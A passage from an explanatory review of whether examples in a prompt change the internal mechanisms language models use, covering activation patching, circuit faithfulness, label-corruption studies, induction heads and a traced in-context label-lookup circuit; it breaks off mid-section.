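# Few-shot and zero-shot prompting: do examples in the prompt change the mechanisms a language model uses?

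## Prompts with and without examples, and what counts as the same mechanism

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Users steer it with a prompt, the text it has to continue. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some worked examples of a task and then a new item to solve. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt describes the task or only hints at it, without giving examples. Neither style retrains the model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that the model's parameters stay frozen while it generates text, so examples can only act through the activity they set off in the network.

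Prompts with and without examples often lead to the same answer, but different parts of the network may produce it. Whether they do is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

### One task, four prompts

Naming the capital of a country is a stock example in this literature. Here it is with Egypt as the query:

| Kind of prompt | Example | What specifies the task |
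|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt: | The two worked pairs |
| Instruction prompt | Give the capital city of this country. Egypt: | A description in words |
| Sentence to complete | The capital city of Egypt is | The wording of the sentence |
| Bare query | Egypt: | Nothing |

Each worked pair is a demonstration, so the few-shot prompt in the table is two-shot. The other three all count as zero-shot, and researchers have used the term for each.

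*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) defines a zero-shot prompt as an instruction followed by the query. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses a base prompt that specifies the task and the answer format. Both papers keep this text when they add demonstrations, so only the examples change. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compare few-shot prompts that have no instruction with instruction prompts that have no examples, so the two share only the final query. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, use incomplete sentences, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language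 Models*, use "zero-shot" to mean the query alone.

Unlike the other prompts, the bare query "Egypt:" doesn't indicate that the task is to name a capital. "Arabic", "pyramids" or a population figure would be equally plausible continuations, and models rarely give the intended answer to such queries. Todd and colleagues removed the demonstrations from test items that each model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got 5.5% of those items right, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 8.2%.

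*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model completes triples of arbitrary words by one of two rules: the last word repeats the first, or it repeats the second. Given only the first two words of a triple, the small model Gemma 2-2B repeats the first word about 1% of the time. Wessel then inserted activations (the numbers that components pass on) from runs with ten demonstrations. Activations from a run on the repeat-the-first rule made the model tend to repeat the first word, and activations from a run on the other rule made it tend to repeat the second. The query was the same each time, so it cannot have determined which rule the model followed.

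A gap between few-shot runs and bare queries may therefore arise simply because the model wasn't looking up capitals at all without the examples, rather than because the examples changed how it looks them up.

Papers use the term "zero-shot" differently, so readers have to check the actual prompts to see what is being compared. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify "The capital city of Japan is" as an instruction-based prompt and reserve "zero-shot" for "Japan:". Davidson and colleagues have one zero-shot setting with instructions and another without.

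### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and the experiments rely on a few features of that design. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream.

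Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head at the last token of "The capital of France is" can look back at "France" and copy something about it forward. In these models heads look only backwards, never ahead. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) stays at one position and transforms what has accumulated there. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the residual stream at the last token after layer $\ell$ is

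$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

where $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP layer. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities for the next token.

Because this is a sum, each component's contribution is a separate term, and a researcher can delete or replace one term and let the rest of the computation run. There are many terms to test, since GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 144 heads and the largest Llama 2 has 5,120.

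Lv and colleagues followed the capital task through GPT-2 small. Two heads, in the layers numbered 9 and 10, attend from the last position to the country name and copy it there. The MLP in layer 10 then adds a vector that turns the residual stream away from the country and towards its capital. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a somewhat different account of the same kind of sentence in a deeper model, where early MLP layers build up the vector at "France" and later heads fetch the capital itself from that position. The two accounts partly overlap, because one of the two heads in GPT-2 small also produces some capitals by itself. Still, there seems to be more than one way to reach the answer, even for one sentence on an easy task.

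### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a part of the model that suffices for some behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as a small subset of the nodes and edges in a graph of the model. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that takes in its output. To check that the subset is enough, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing each outside contribution with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on some other prompt.

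Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it to deleting the activation. An activation may carry many facts at once (that the text is English, that it concerns a place, which place it is), and zeroing it destroys them all. Patching in the value from a well-chosen second prompt changes one fact and leaves the others intact.

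Suppose the clean prompt is "The capital city of Egypt is" and the corrupted prompt is "The capital city of Japan is". We measure the logit of "Cairo" minus the logit of "Tokyo", a type of measure that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends. In this invented example, the difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one.

1. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the output of every head.
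2. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, but overwrites the output of one head at the last position with its saved value. All later layers compute as usual.
3. The measure rises from −4 to +2. That is 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, so this head restores 75% of the difference.
4. The researcher repeats the run for every other head. Most of them leave the measure near −4.

The head evidently carries the identity of the country. It may have nothing to do with capitals, because a capital completes both prompts and patching only detects what differs between them. To find components that carry the task, one would keep Egypt and change the relation, for instance to "The currency used in Egypt is". Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar pair for the Colosseum, with "in the city of" against "in the country of". Patching between few-shot and zero-shot prompts is therefore awkward, because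 they differ in length, layout and vocabulary, and the patch picks up all of these differences.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the model needs it. A head can pass one test and fail the other. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, disabling one of them changes nothing, even though the model was using both. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads, which take over only when a researcher disables the usual one.

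For a whole circuit the usual score is faithfulness, which Rai and colleagues define as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure such as the logit difference, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every circuit component patched from the corrupted prompt. In the example, $m(G)$ is 4 and $m(\varnothing)$ is −4, so a circuit that reaches +3 by itself has a faithfulness of 7/8, or 0.875. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how far the circuit's whole next-token distribution is from the full model's, so a lower number is better.

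High faithfulness on a mixed set of prompts doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues built a dataset that was half additions and half questions about which object is in which box, and ran an ordinary circuit search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The search returned a single circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions. But a circuit found using only the additions scored −0.17 on the box questions, and one found using only the box questions scored 0.12 on the additions. The joint circuit had combined two mechanisms. A circuit found using a mix of few-shot and zero-shot prompts could likewise be faithful on both without showing whether they share a mechanism.

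### Working out the task and carrying it out

Answering "Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt:" takes two kinds of work. Something in the model has to extract from the pairs that capitals are wanted, which is task identification. Something then has to get from Egypt to Cairo, which is task execution. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, write the split as

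$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $T$ is the model, $S$ the demonstrations and $x$ the query. The part $\mathcal{A}$ condenses the demonstrations into one vector, and the part $f$ applies that vector to the query without consulting the demonstrations again.

A model's computation might not divide this neatly, since later layers can always attend to the examples. Hendel and colleagues tested whether it does by computing the vector with a dummy query, then inserting it into a run on the real query without examples. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of few-shot prompting, while the query alone reached only 10–20%. Todd and colleagues reach a similar view with their function vector, a sum of average outputs from a few influential attention heads. Adding it to the residual stream has little effect in late layers. If the vector contained the answer, adding it late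 should still work, so they conclude that it triggers further computation instead of performing the task.

Given this split, the model could easily execute the task the same way for two prompts but identify it differently. A few-shot prompt leaves the task implicit in the pairs, while an instruction prompt includes the word "capital", and Yang and colleagues expect identification to differ between the two styles. But both prompts then need the link between Egypt and Cairo, which the model stores in its weights, and storing it separately for each style would be wasteful.

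This is only a plausibility argument. Lv and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has at least two components that can turn a country into a capital, and different prompts might use different ones. Identifying the task and executing it can also overlap. In *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 paper on factual recall, the MLP layers respond to "England has the capital city of" by raising the logits of Budapest, Oslo, Vienna and Copenhagen, and they do so almost regardless of the country in the prompt. This boost reflects the task and is also part of producing the answer.

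Word order may also affect where the model combines the country and the task, even between zero-shot prompts with nearly the same words. Attention heads only use the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Egypt" can reflect the task in "The capital city of Egypt is" but not in "Egypt has the capital city of". In a few-shot prompt, the vector can reflect the task with either wording, because the demonstrations come first.

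### Four senses of "same mechanism"

Suppose a researcher has two prompts that both yield "Cairo". The claim that they use the same mechanism could mean any of these:

| Sense | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Same components | The heads and MLP layers that matter for the answer |
| Same computation | What those components contribute, so that one run's outputs can stand in for the other's |
| Same wiring | The edges along which components feed one another |
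| Same strength | The size of each component's effect |

A toy model with only four working parts shows how these can differ. Head D attends to the answers in demonstrations and writes a "capital" signal into the residual stream. Head W attends to the word "capital" and writes the same signal. Head S copies the country to the last position. MLP layer M combines the country with the signal and raises the logit of the right city by the strength of the signal. The logit of "pyramids" after "Egypt" is 2 in every prompt.

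With three demonstrations, D writes a signal of strength 3, and "Cairo" outscores "pyramids" by 3 to 2. With an instruction, W writes a signal of strength 3, and the result is the same. Two researchers can measure this correctly and still reach different conclusions. One lists the important heads, finds D and S for the first prompt and W and S for the second, and reports that the mechanisms differ. The other replaces W's output with D's, sees no change, and reports a common mechanism.

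If we remove two of the three demonstrations, D writes a signal of only 1, and the answer changes to "Pyramids". The components, the computation and the wiring are the same as before, so the weaker signal alone changed the answer. The wiring can also change on its own. With a different phrasing, D might pass its signal to S, which sends it on to M along with the country, and the answer would still be "Cairo".

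Finding the same attention head in two circuits doesn't show that it contributes the same thing to both. Yang and colleagues translated the outputs of individual heads into vocabulary words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of one head translates to words like "cities" on prompts about capitals, with or without demonstrations, but to words like "companies" on prompts about who makes a product.

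Conversely, circuits can differ in wiring and still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges, yet they worked on one another's prompts, and their internal activity was interchangeable. The likely reason is that several paths can do the same job, the circuit search has to keep one of them, and small differences in the prompts affect which one it keeps. A difference in edges is therefore weak evidence for a difference in mechanism unless a functional test supports it.

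It is harder to decide whether a difference in strength counts as a difference in mechanism. In Wessel's experiments, largely the same heads ranked highest with one demonstration as with ten, while the effect of individual heads increased up to eightfold. It seems natural to call this one mechanism at two strengths. But common methods keep only a fixed number of top-ranked heads, ten for GPT-J in Todd and colleagues' work and twenty in Davidson and colleagues'. A head that slips from tenth place to fifteenth drops off the shorter list, which can make a change in strength look like a change in mechanism.

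### Why the prompt format matters

Examples in the prompt might change which components produce the answer and what those components compute, or they might only change how the model identifies the task and how strongly the same components respond.

Most circuits come from one narrow kind of prompt. Rai and colleagues describe the standard workflow, in which researchers pick a task, write a dataset to represent it, extract one circuit and treat it as the mechanism for the task. Researchers following this workflow don't check whether the model uses the same computation for every prompt, and Rai and colleagues found that a circuit from one variant of a task often fails on another. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports conclusions only about the kinds of prompt in the experiment. But users phrase the same request as a question, an order, a list of examples or a half-finished sentence.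 Anyone who locates the heads for capitals using "The capital of X is", and hopes to monitor or edit them, needs to know whether the model still uses those heads when a user types in three examples.

The published studies examined different parts of the model, which makes their conclusions sound more contradictory than they may be. Davidson and colleagues looked at heads that convey the task and concluded that demonstrations and instructions elicit "partly overlapping mechanisms", which they see as a difficulty for monitoring. Bhaskar and colleagues compared whole circuits, using edges throughout the model, and inferred that the two styles rely on shared mechanisms. Lv and colleagues looked at heads that feed the final answer and reported mostly the same influential heads with no, one and two demonstrations. Their prompts gave the model a sentence to complete, whereas the other two studies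 used instructions.

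## Behavioural tests of what examples contribute

Researchers can test what a model takes from its examples by corrupting one feature of them and checking whether the answers get worse. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) corrupted the labels. In a sentiment task, where each demonstration pairs a review with "positive" or "negative", they kept the reviews but chose the labels at random, so about half the labels were wrong.

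They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They ran each model in two ways, the usual one and one that scores how well each label predicts the input, and counted the results as 12 models. Few-shot prompts normally had 16 demonstrations. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only the input in a minimal template, close to a bare query, and its answer was the permitted label to which it assigned the highest probability.

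Models usually scored higher with correct demonstrations than with none, and they kept most of that gain when the labels were random. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for models run in the usual way. Listing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no demonstrations.

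Min and colleagues inferred that the models had already learned to connect praise with "positive" during training, and that the examples mostly indicated the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout. They also hypothesised that demonstrations and instructions "largely have the same role", but left most of the testing to others. If the hypothesis holds, the two kinds of prompt may differ only in how the model identifies the task.

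### Labels the model cannot guess

Random labels can only be harmless if the model doesn't need the pairs. Later experiments used labels that make the pairs matter. Here is how each kind would treat a glowing film review:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label on the glowing review | What the model needs for the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Existing knowledge or the pairs |
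| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Existing knowledge |
| Arbitrary | "foo", every time | The pairs |
| Flipped | "negative", every time | The pairs, against existing knowledge |

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared the first three kinds on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Their arbitrary labels were mostly numbers. They removed any hint about the task from the template and drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every test item, so no model could have memorised the assignment.

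Pan and colleagues distinguish task recognition, in which a model identifies a task and then executes it from stored knowledge, from task learning, in which it has to get the mapping from the prompt. They tested task recognition with random labels. Even the smallest GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points, but accuracy hardly rose with model size or with more demonstrations. When they tested task learning with arbitrary labels, such as numbers, accuracy rose with both. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with correct labels in words.

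This explains part of the earlier result, because random labels do more harm in larger models and with more examples, and Min and colleagues mostly used models of up to 13 billion parameters with 16 demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) adds that accuracy misses some of the effect. On tasks a model could do at all, random labels nearly always lowered the probability it gave to the correct label, sometimes with little change in accuracy. The paper also tested models on a new task, which was to tell which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. The task could not have been in any model's training data, and all but one of the models beat chance.

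Flipping the labels in the examples tests whether a model follows the examples or what it already knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels should score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, even at the largest size. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions), stayed at or above chance. Instruction tuning helped when the labels were "foo" and "bar", and the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues concluded that small models ignore flipped labels and large ones can override their training.

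Later studies cast doubt on both parts of that conclusion. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, but with less certainty than normal labels, and adding examples didn't close the gap. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 comparison of model architectures, reports that all the models it covers learned flipped labels to some degree, including two with under 1.5 billion parameters.

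Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues the opposite for models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flipped label on about 52% of film reviews after eight demonstrations, which is a more useful figure. Its answers seem to depend on both the examples and its training. Wei and colleagues used four times as many demonstrations for a two-way task.

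Examples can also cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked small base models (models without instruction tuning) whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. The models he also tested without examples were right 90–100% of the time. After eight examples all labelled "cat", none of six models got more than 12% of the dogs right. This is compatible with random labels being harmless, because random labels still show the model both possible answers. When Liu used five nonsense words as labels, in no consistent pattern, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". So the examples restrict which answers the model is likely to give, as well as indicating the task.

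Wrong labels reduce accuracy most when the model has no other information about the task. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used two tasks on which models are at chance without examples: identifying an unstated arithmetic operation and translating made-up words. A single wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58, and accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven correct ones. When the wrong demonstration made Qwen3-4B change a correct answer on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed that demonstration's rule 81% of the time.

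These results put some constraints on the mechanism. If the experimenter assigns numbers to classes afresh for each prompt, the assignment can't be in the weights, and something must carry it from the demonstrations to the query. A bare query gives that machinery nothing to work on. (How the model looks up an arbitrary label is a matter for circuit tracing.)

Some of the computation may not be specific to few-shot prompts. The model could judge the review as usual and then replace "negative" with "foo". Pan and colleagues allow for something like this when they note that models may map new patterns back to concepts from training. An instruction can also state an arbitrary mapping ("answer foo if the review is negative"), and the model might use the same lookup whether the mapping comes from an instruction or from examples. Kossen and colleagues tried instructions that told the model about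 the flipped labels. These helped when there were few examples and made no difference once there were many. This is what one would expect if instructions and examples supply the same information, but it doesn't establish that the same components process it.

### Whether examples still help

Most of the models in the early studies had no instruction tuning, so examples were often the only practical way to specify a task. Newer models can usually follow a plain request, and examples now help less consistently.

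The clearest evidence that examples help newer models less comes from school mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned models problems from GSM8K and MATH, always with an instruction to reason step by step. Adding eight worked solutions mostly left accuracy the same or lowered it for the Qwen2.5 models and others of that generation. It improved accuracy for older models such as Llama 2 7B and for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. Scrambling the worked solutions, or replacing their words with "XXX", had little effect on the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models in most settings.

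If a model makes so little use of its examples, its few-shot and zero-shot circuits could match simply because it solves the problem from the instruction in both cases. We would then learn very little from the match about what examples do when the model relies on them.

Examples can make reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, perform worse. *From Harm to Help*, a 2025 paper, reports that five such models performed worse with worked reasoning examples than with no examples. Two of the five had been trained on reasoning in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the explanation. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may behave differently.

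Results for classification are more positive. Krishna Kumar added eight correct demonstrations to an instruction prompt, which raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3% over eight datasets. Most of the gains came where the model had been weak, and accuracy on one paraphrase dataset fell from 69.2% to 64.6%. Gains were also uneven on *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text. Instruction-tuned models gained little from examples, base models gained more, and accuracy sometimes fell as examples were added.

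Examples do not always help base models, so it is too simple to say that base models need them and tuned models don't. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports results for five base models on GSM8K and a set of medical calculations, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. The paper's text describes the effect of examples as an improvement, but its figures show that each model gained on one dataset and lost on the other. For Qwen3-8B, examples lowered the GSM8K score from 97.65% to 92.95% and raised the medical score from 52.05% to 72.40%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved on GSM8K and got worse on the medical problems.

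Examples seem to help most reliably when the task is new to the model. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) arranged fruit names on a hidden grid and showed models a random walk between neighbouring fruits. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Demonstrations were complete puzzles of the same kind with the fruits in other places, so the model couldn't just copy an answer. These demonstrations raised the accuracy of all three Qwen3 models on all five grid shapes. Similar demonstrations helped various models with abstract visual puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello.

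Matsutani and colleagues caution that some of the gain on the grids comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidates. Their "zero-shot" prompt also contains a few solved pairs, to show what "two steps to the right" means. They therefore compare a few examples from one grid with many more from others, and do not test prompts without examples.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

A difference in accuracy needn't reflect a difference in how the model works out its answers. Cheng and colleagues found that common evaluation software for GSM8K took the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models tended to put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the software often misread it. With examples, the models used a layout that the software could read. When the script was corrected, the zero-shot score rose above the few-shot score, although the responses hadn't changed.

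Examples may raise accuracy without teaching the model much about the task. Krishna Kumar tested a Llama model on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Without examples, it scored 40.6%, which is worse than guessing. Eight correctly labelled examples raised its accuracy to 78.4%, but eight with flipped labels still raised it to 71.6%, so learning the correct labels can't account for most of the improvement. Perhaps the examples only made the model more likely to give one of the two answers, without changing how it compared the questions.

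A model may also have the information it needs but fail to use it. In the fruit puzzles, Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the grid from the model's activations. The classifier worked about equally well with and without extra demonstrations, even though the model's answers were much better with them. Erasing the grid from the activations also hurt the answers more when the demonstrations were present. The model apparently built a map in both cases, in somewhat different forms, but relied on it more when it had the demonstrations. The scores alone would have fit equally well with a model that built a map only when given other puzzles.

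Equal accuracy is also an unreliable sign that the mechanism is the same. *ReJump* (2025) describes an experiment in which two models saw zero to three worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The examples didn't consistently improve accuracy, but they changed how the models checked their work and went back to earlier steps. They had less effect on how the models split up the problems.

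Cheng and colleagues also compared which of the 1,319 GSM8K problems Llama 3.1 8B got wrong with and without examples. It got 183 wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the mismatch, and the examples evidently changed something in the computation. They may only have changed the outcome on problems where right and wrong answers were almost equally likely. Two wordings of the same instruction might produce as large a mismatch, and without that comparison the mismatch can't be attributed to the examples in particular.

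## Circuits traced inside a single prompt style

Accuracy doesn't show what the examples do inside the network, so researchers have traced how information moves from token to token. The most detailed traces each cover one style of prompt, either with examples or with an instruction. Any comparison of the two styles therefore has to draw on separate studies.

### Induction heads

The oldest part of the account is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence the way it went last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied such heads in 34 transformers. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Last time, "sat" came after "cat", so an induction head makes "sat" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers:

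1. In an earlier layer, a head at "sat" looks one position back and records in the residual stream at "sat" that the previous word was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" searches for a position whose previous word was "cat", and finds "sat".
3. It copies "sat" to the current position, which raises the logit of "sat".

An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing it separately with the current one. The word "sat" doesn't show what came before it, so a head in an earlier layer has to add that information at its position. One-layer models have no earlier layer, and Olsson and colleagues found that they never form induction heads.

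Each head makes this comparison with vectors. The current position supplies a search vector, and each earlier position supplies a key. The better a key fits the search vector, the more attention its position receives. Each position also supplies a value, which is what the head copies from it. In the example, the key at "sat" means "comes after cat" and the value means "sat". (The usual name for the search vector is "query", but it has nothing to do with the query at the end of a few-shot prompt.)

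Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. This measure covers more than few-shot prompting. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and researchers still disagree about how much induction heads contribute to few-shot prompting compared with the heads that produce function vectors.

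One head in a model with 13 billion parameters came close to few-shot classification. Each line of the text contained two words that followed one of four templates, along with a number identifying the template. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which follows the same template (a month, then an animal), rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Over a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. So a head can match lines by the kinds of things they contain as well as by exact words.

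### How Gemma-2 combines its examples

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (*Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, 2025) identified which positions in a few-shot prompt must pass information to which others. They used Gemma-2 2B and five simple tasks. To cut the route from one position to another, they replaced the keys and values that travel along it with those from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head at once. They then measured how many answers the model still got right with most routes cut.

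The analysis began with the simplest circuit that could work, which processes each example separately and combines the results only at the end. In the prompt "Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt:", "Santiago" receives information from "Chile", and "Paris" receives information from "France". The final colon then receives information from both capitals and from "Egypt".

This was nearly enough for some tasks and far from enough for others. With ten demonstrations, the accuracies were:

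| Task | Full model | Examples processed separately | With routes between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | Not needed |

For most tasks, the extra routes only had to connect neighbouring examples, such as "Chile" to "France" and "Santiago" to "Paris", but the capitalisation task needed routes from each answer to all later answers. The links between examples are mostly in the lower half of the network, and the links to the final position are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The model thus seems to adjust its representation of each example using earlier ones before it combines them. With ten demonstrations, the same circuits recovered at least 90% of the accuracy of the 9- and 27-billion-parameter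 versions.

Bakalova and colleagues then tested what information these routes carry. When they replaced the activations passed on from the capitals in the examples with activations from other correct pairs, accuracy didn't drop. When the replacements came from mismatched pairs, such as France with London, the model failed. The final position therefore receives the relation between country and capital, regardless of which countries illustrate it. The routes between examples mostly carry less specific information, such as the fact that the inputs are countries and the outputs are cities.

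The sport task was an exception, since the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs. The examples only need to show that the inputs are athletes and the outputs are sports. This could explain why random labels did so little harm in the experiments by Min and colleagues.

Communication between examples becomes more important when the examples are ambiguous. The verb "put" is the same in the present and the past, so the pair "put: put" could equally be an example of copying. When seven of the ten pairs were ambiguous in this way, the full model still got 95% right, but the circuit that processes examples separately got only 56%, mostly because it copied the query.

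Replacing what the clear pairs passed to the final position lowered accuracy from 90% to 46%, even though the replacements came from prompts that contained only clear pairs. What the clear pairs pass on must therefore depend on whether ambiguous pairs are present, and this helps the model identify the right task. Replacing what the ambiguous pairs passed on made little difference, which suggests that the model does not rely on them to carry task information from the clear pairs to the final position.

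The final position doesn't behave like an induction head in these tasks. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or the search vectors on the last set of routes with those from other prompts for the same task, accuracy barely changed. The model evidently doesn't pick out the examples that most resemble the query. That makes sense when the task is naming capitals, because Chile illustrates the relation as well as France does.

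### A lookup for "foo" and "bar"

With arbitrary labels, the examples have to supply the answer as well as the task. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three base models handle this: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Here is an invented prompt in their format:

```
The bus never came -> bar
We laughed all evening -> foo
The roof leaked again -> bar
The bread was still warm -> foo
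My suitcase arrived broken ->
```

The answer should be "bar", since that label goes with bad experiences. Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, gets there roughly as follows:

1. **Labels.** The residual stream at each label token carries the identity of the label, "foo" or "bar". This will serve as the value.
2. **Writer heads.** About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 look back from each label to its sentence and add the sentence's class, here good or bad. This will serve as the key.
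3. **The new sentence.** At the final arrow, the model works out the class of "My suitcase arrived broken". Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, do a large part of this.
4. **Reader heads.** About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the keys at the label tokens. They attend to the labels whose keys match and copy their values to the arrow.
5. **Output.** Later heads and MLP layers turn what the readers have collected into a higher logit for "bar".

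The readers work much like induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of a repeated word.

Gao and Gao tested the steps by patching between prompts that differ in one respect. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. Each extra nat multiplies the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other's by about 2.7.

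Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt lowered Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats, enough to reverse its answer. The value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of this change. Patching only the values of the eight reader heads with the sharpest attention lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while patching their keys raised it by 0.56 nats.

Changing a sentence produced the opposite pattern. Replacing one example's sentence with one of the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. The same eight readers now carried 0.55 nats through their keys and nothing in that direction through their values. A new sentence of the same class hardly changed the margin. So the label token stores the label and the class of the preceding sentence separately. The sentence's class helps determine where the readers attend, and the label helps determine what they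 copy. The sentence effect was much smaller in the other two models, at 0.23 nats in Llama and 0.33 in SmolLM3.

To test the readers as a group, Gao and Gao inserted the outputs of twenty of them from a prompt with a changed sentence into the original run. With rare words as labels, this reproduced 1.08 nats of the 1.80-nat difference between the two prompts. The corresponding twenty readers reproduced the whole effect in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama. Removing twenty readers from Qwen caused a loss of 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers caused none.

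No single reader is essential, and the most important one was worth only 0.09 nats. A list of the ten strongest heads would therefore miss most of this circuit. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers partly to the limited output of each head, since none directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. But after they removed seventeen readers, amplifying the other three fourfold made up at most about half of the loss, so the seventeen must also have carried information that the three lacked.

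### What turns the lookup on

The lookup works poorly if each label appears only once. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

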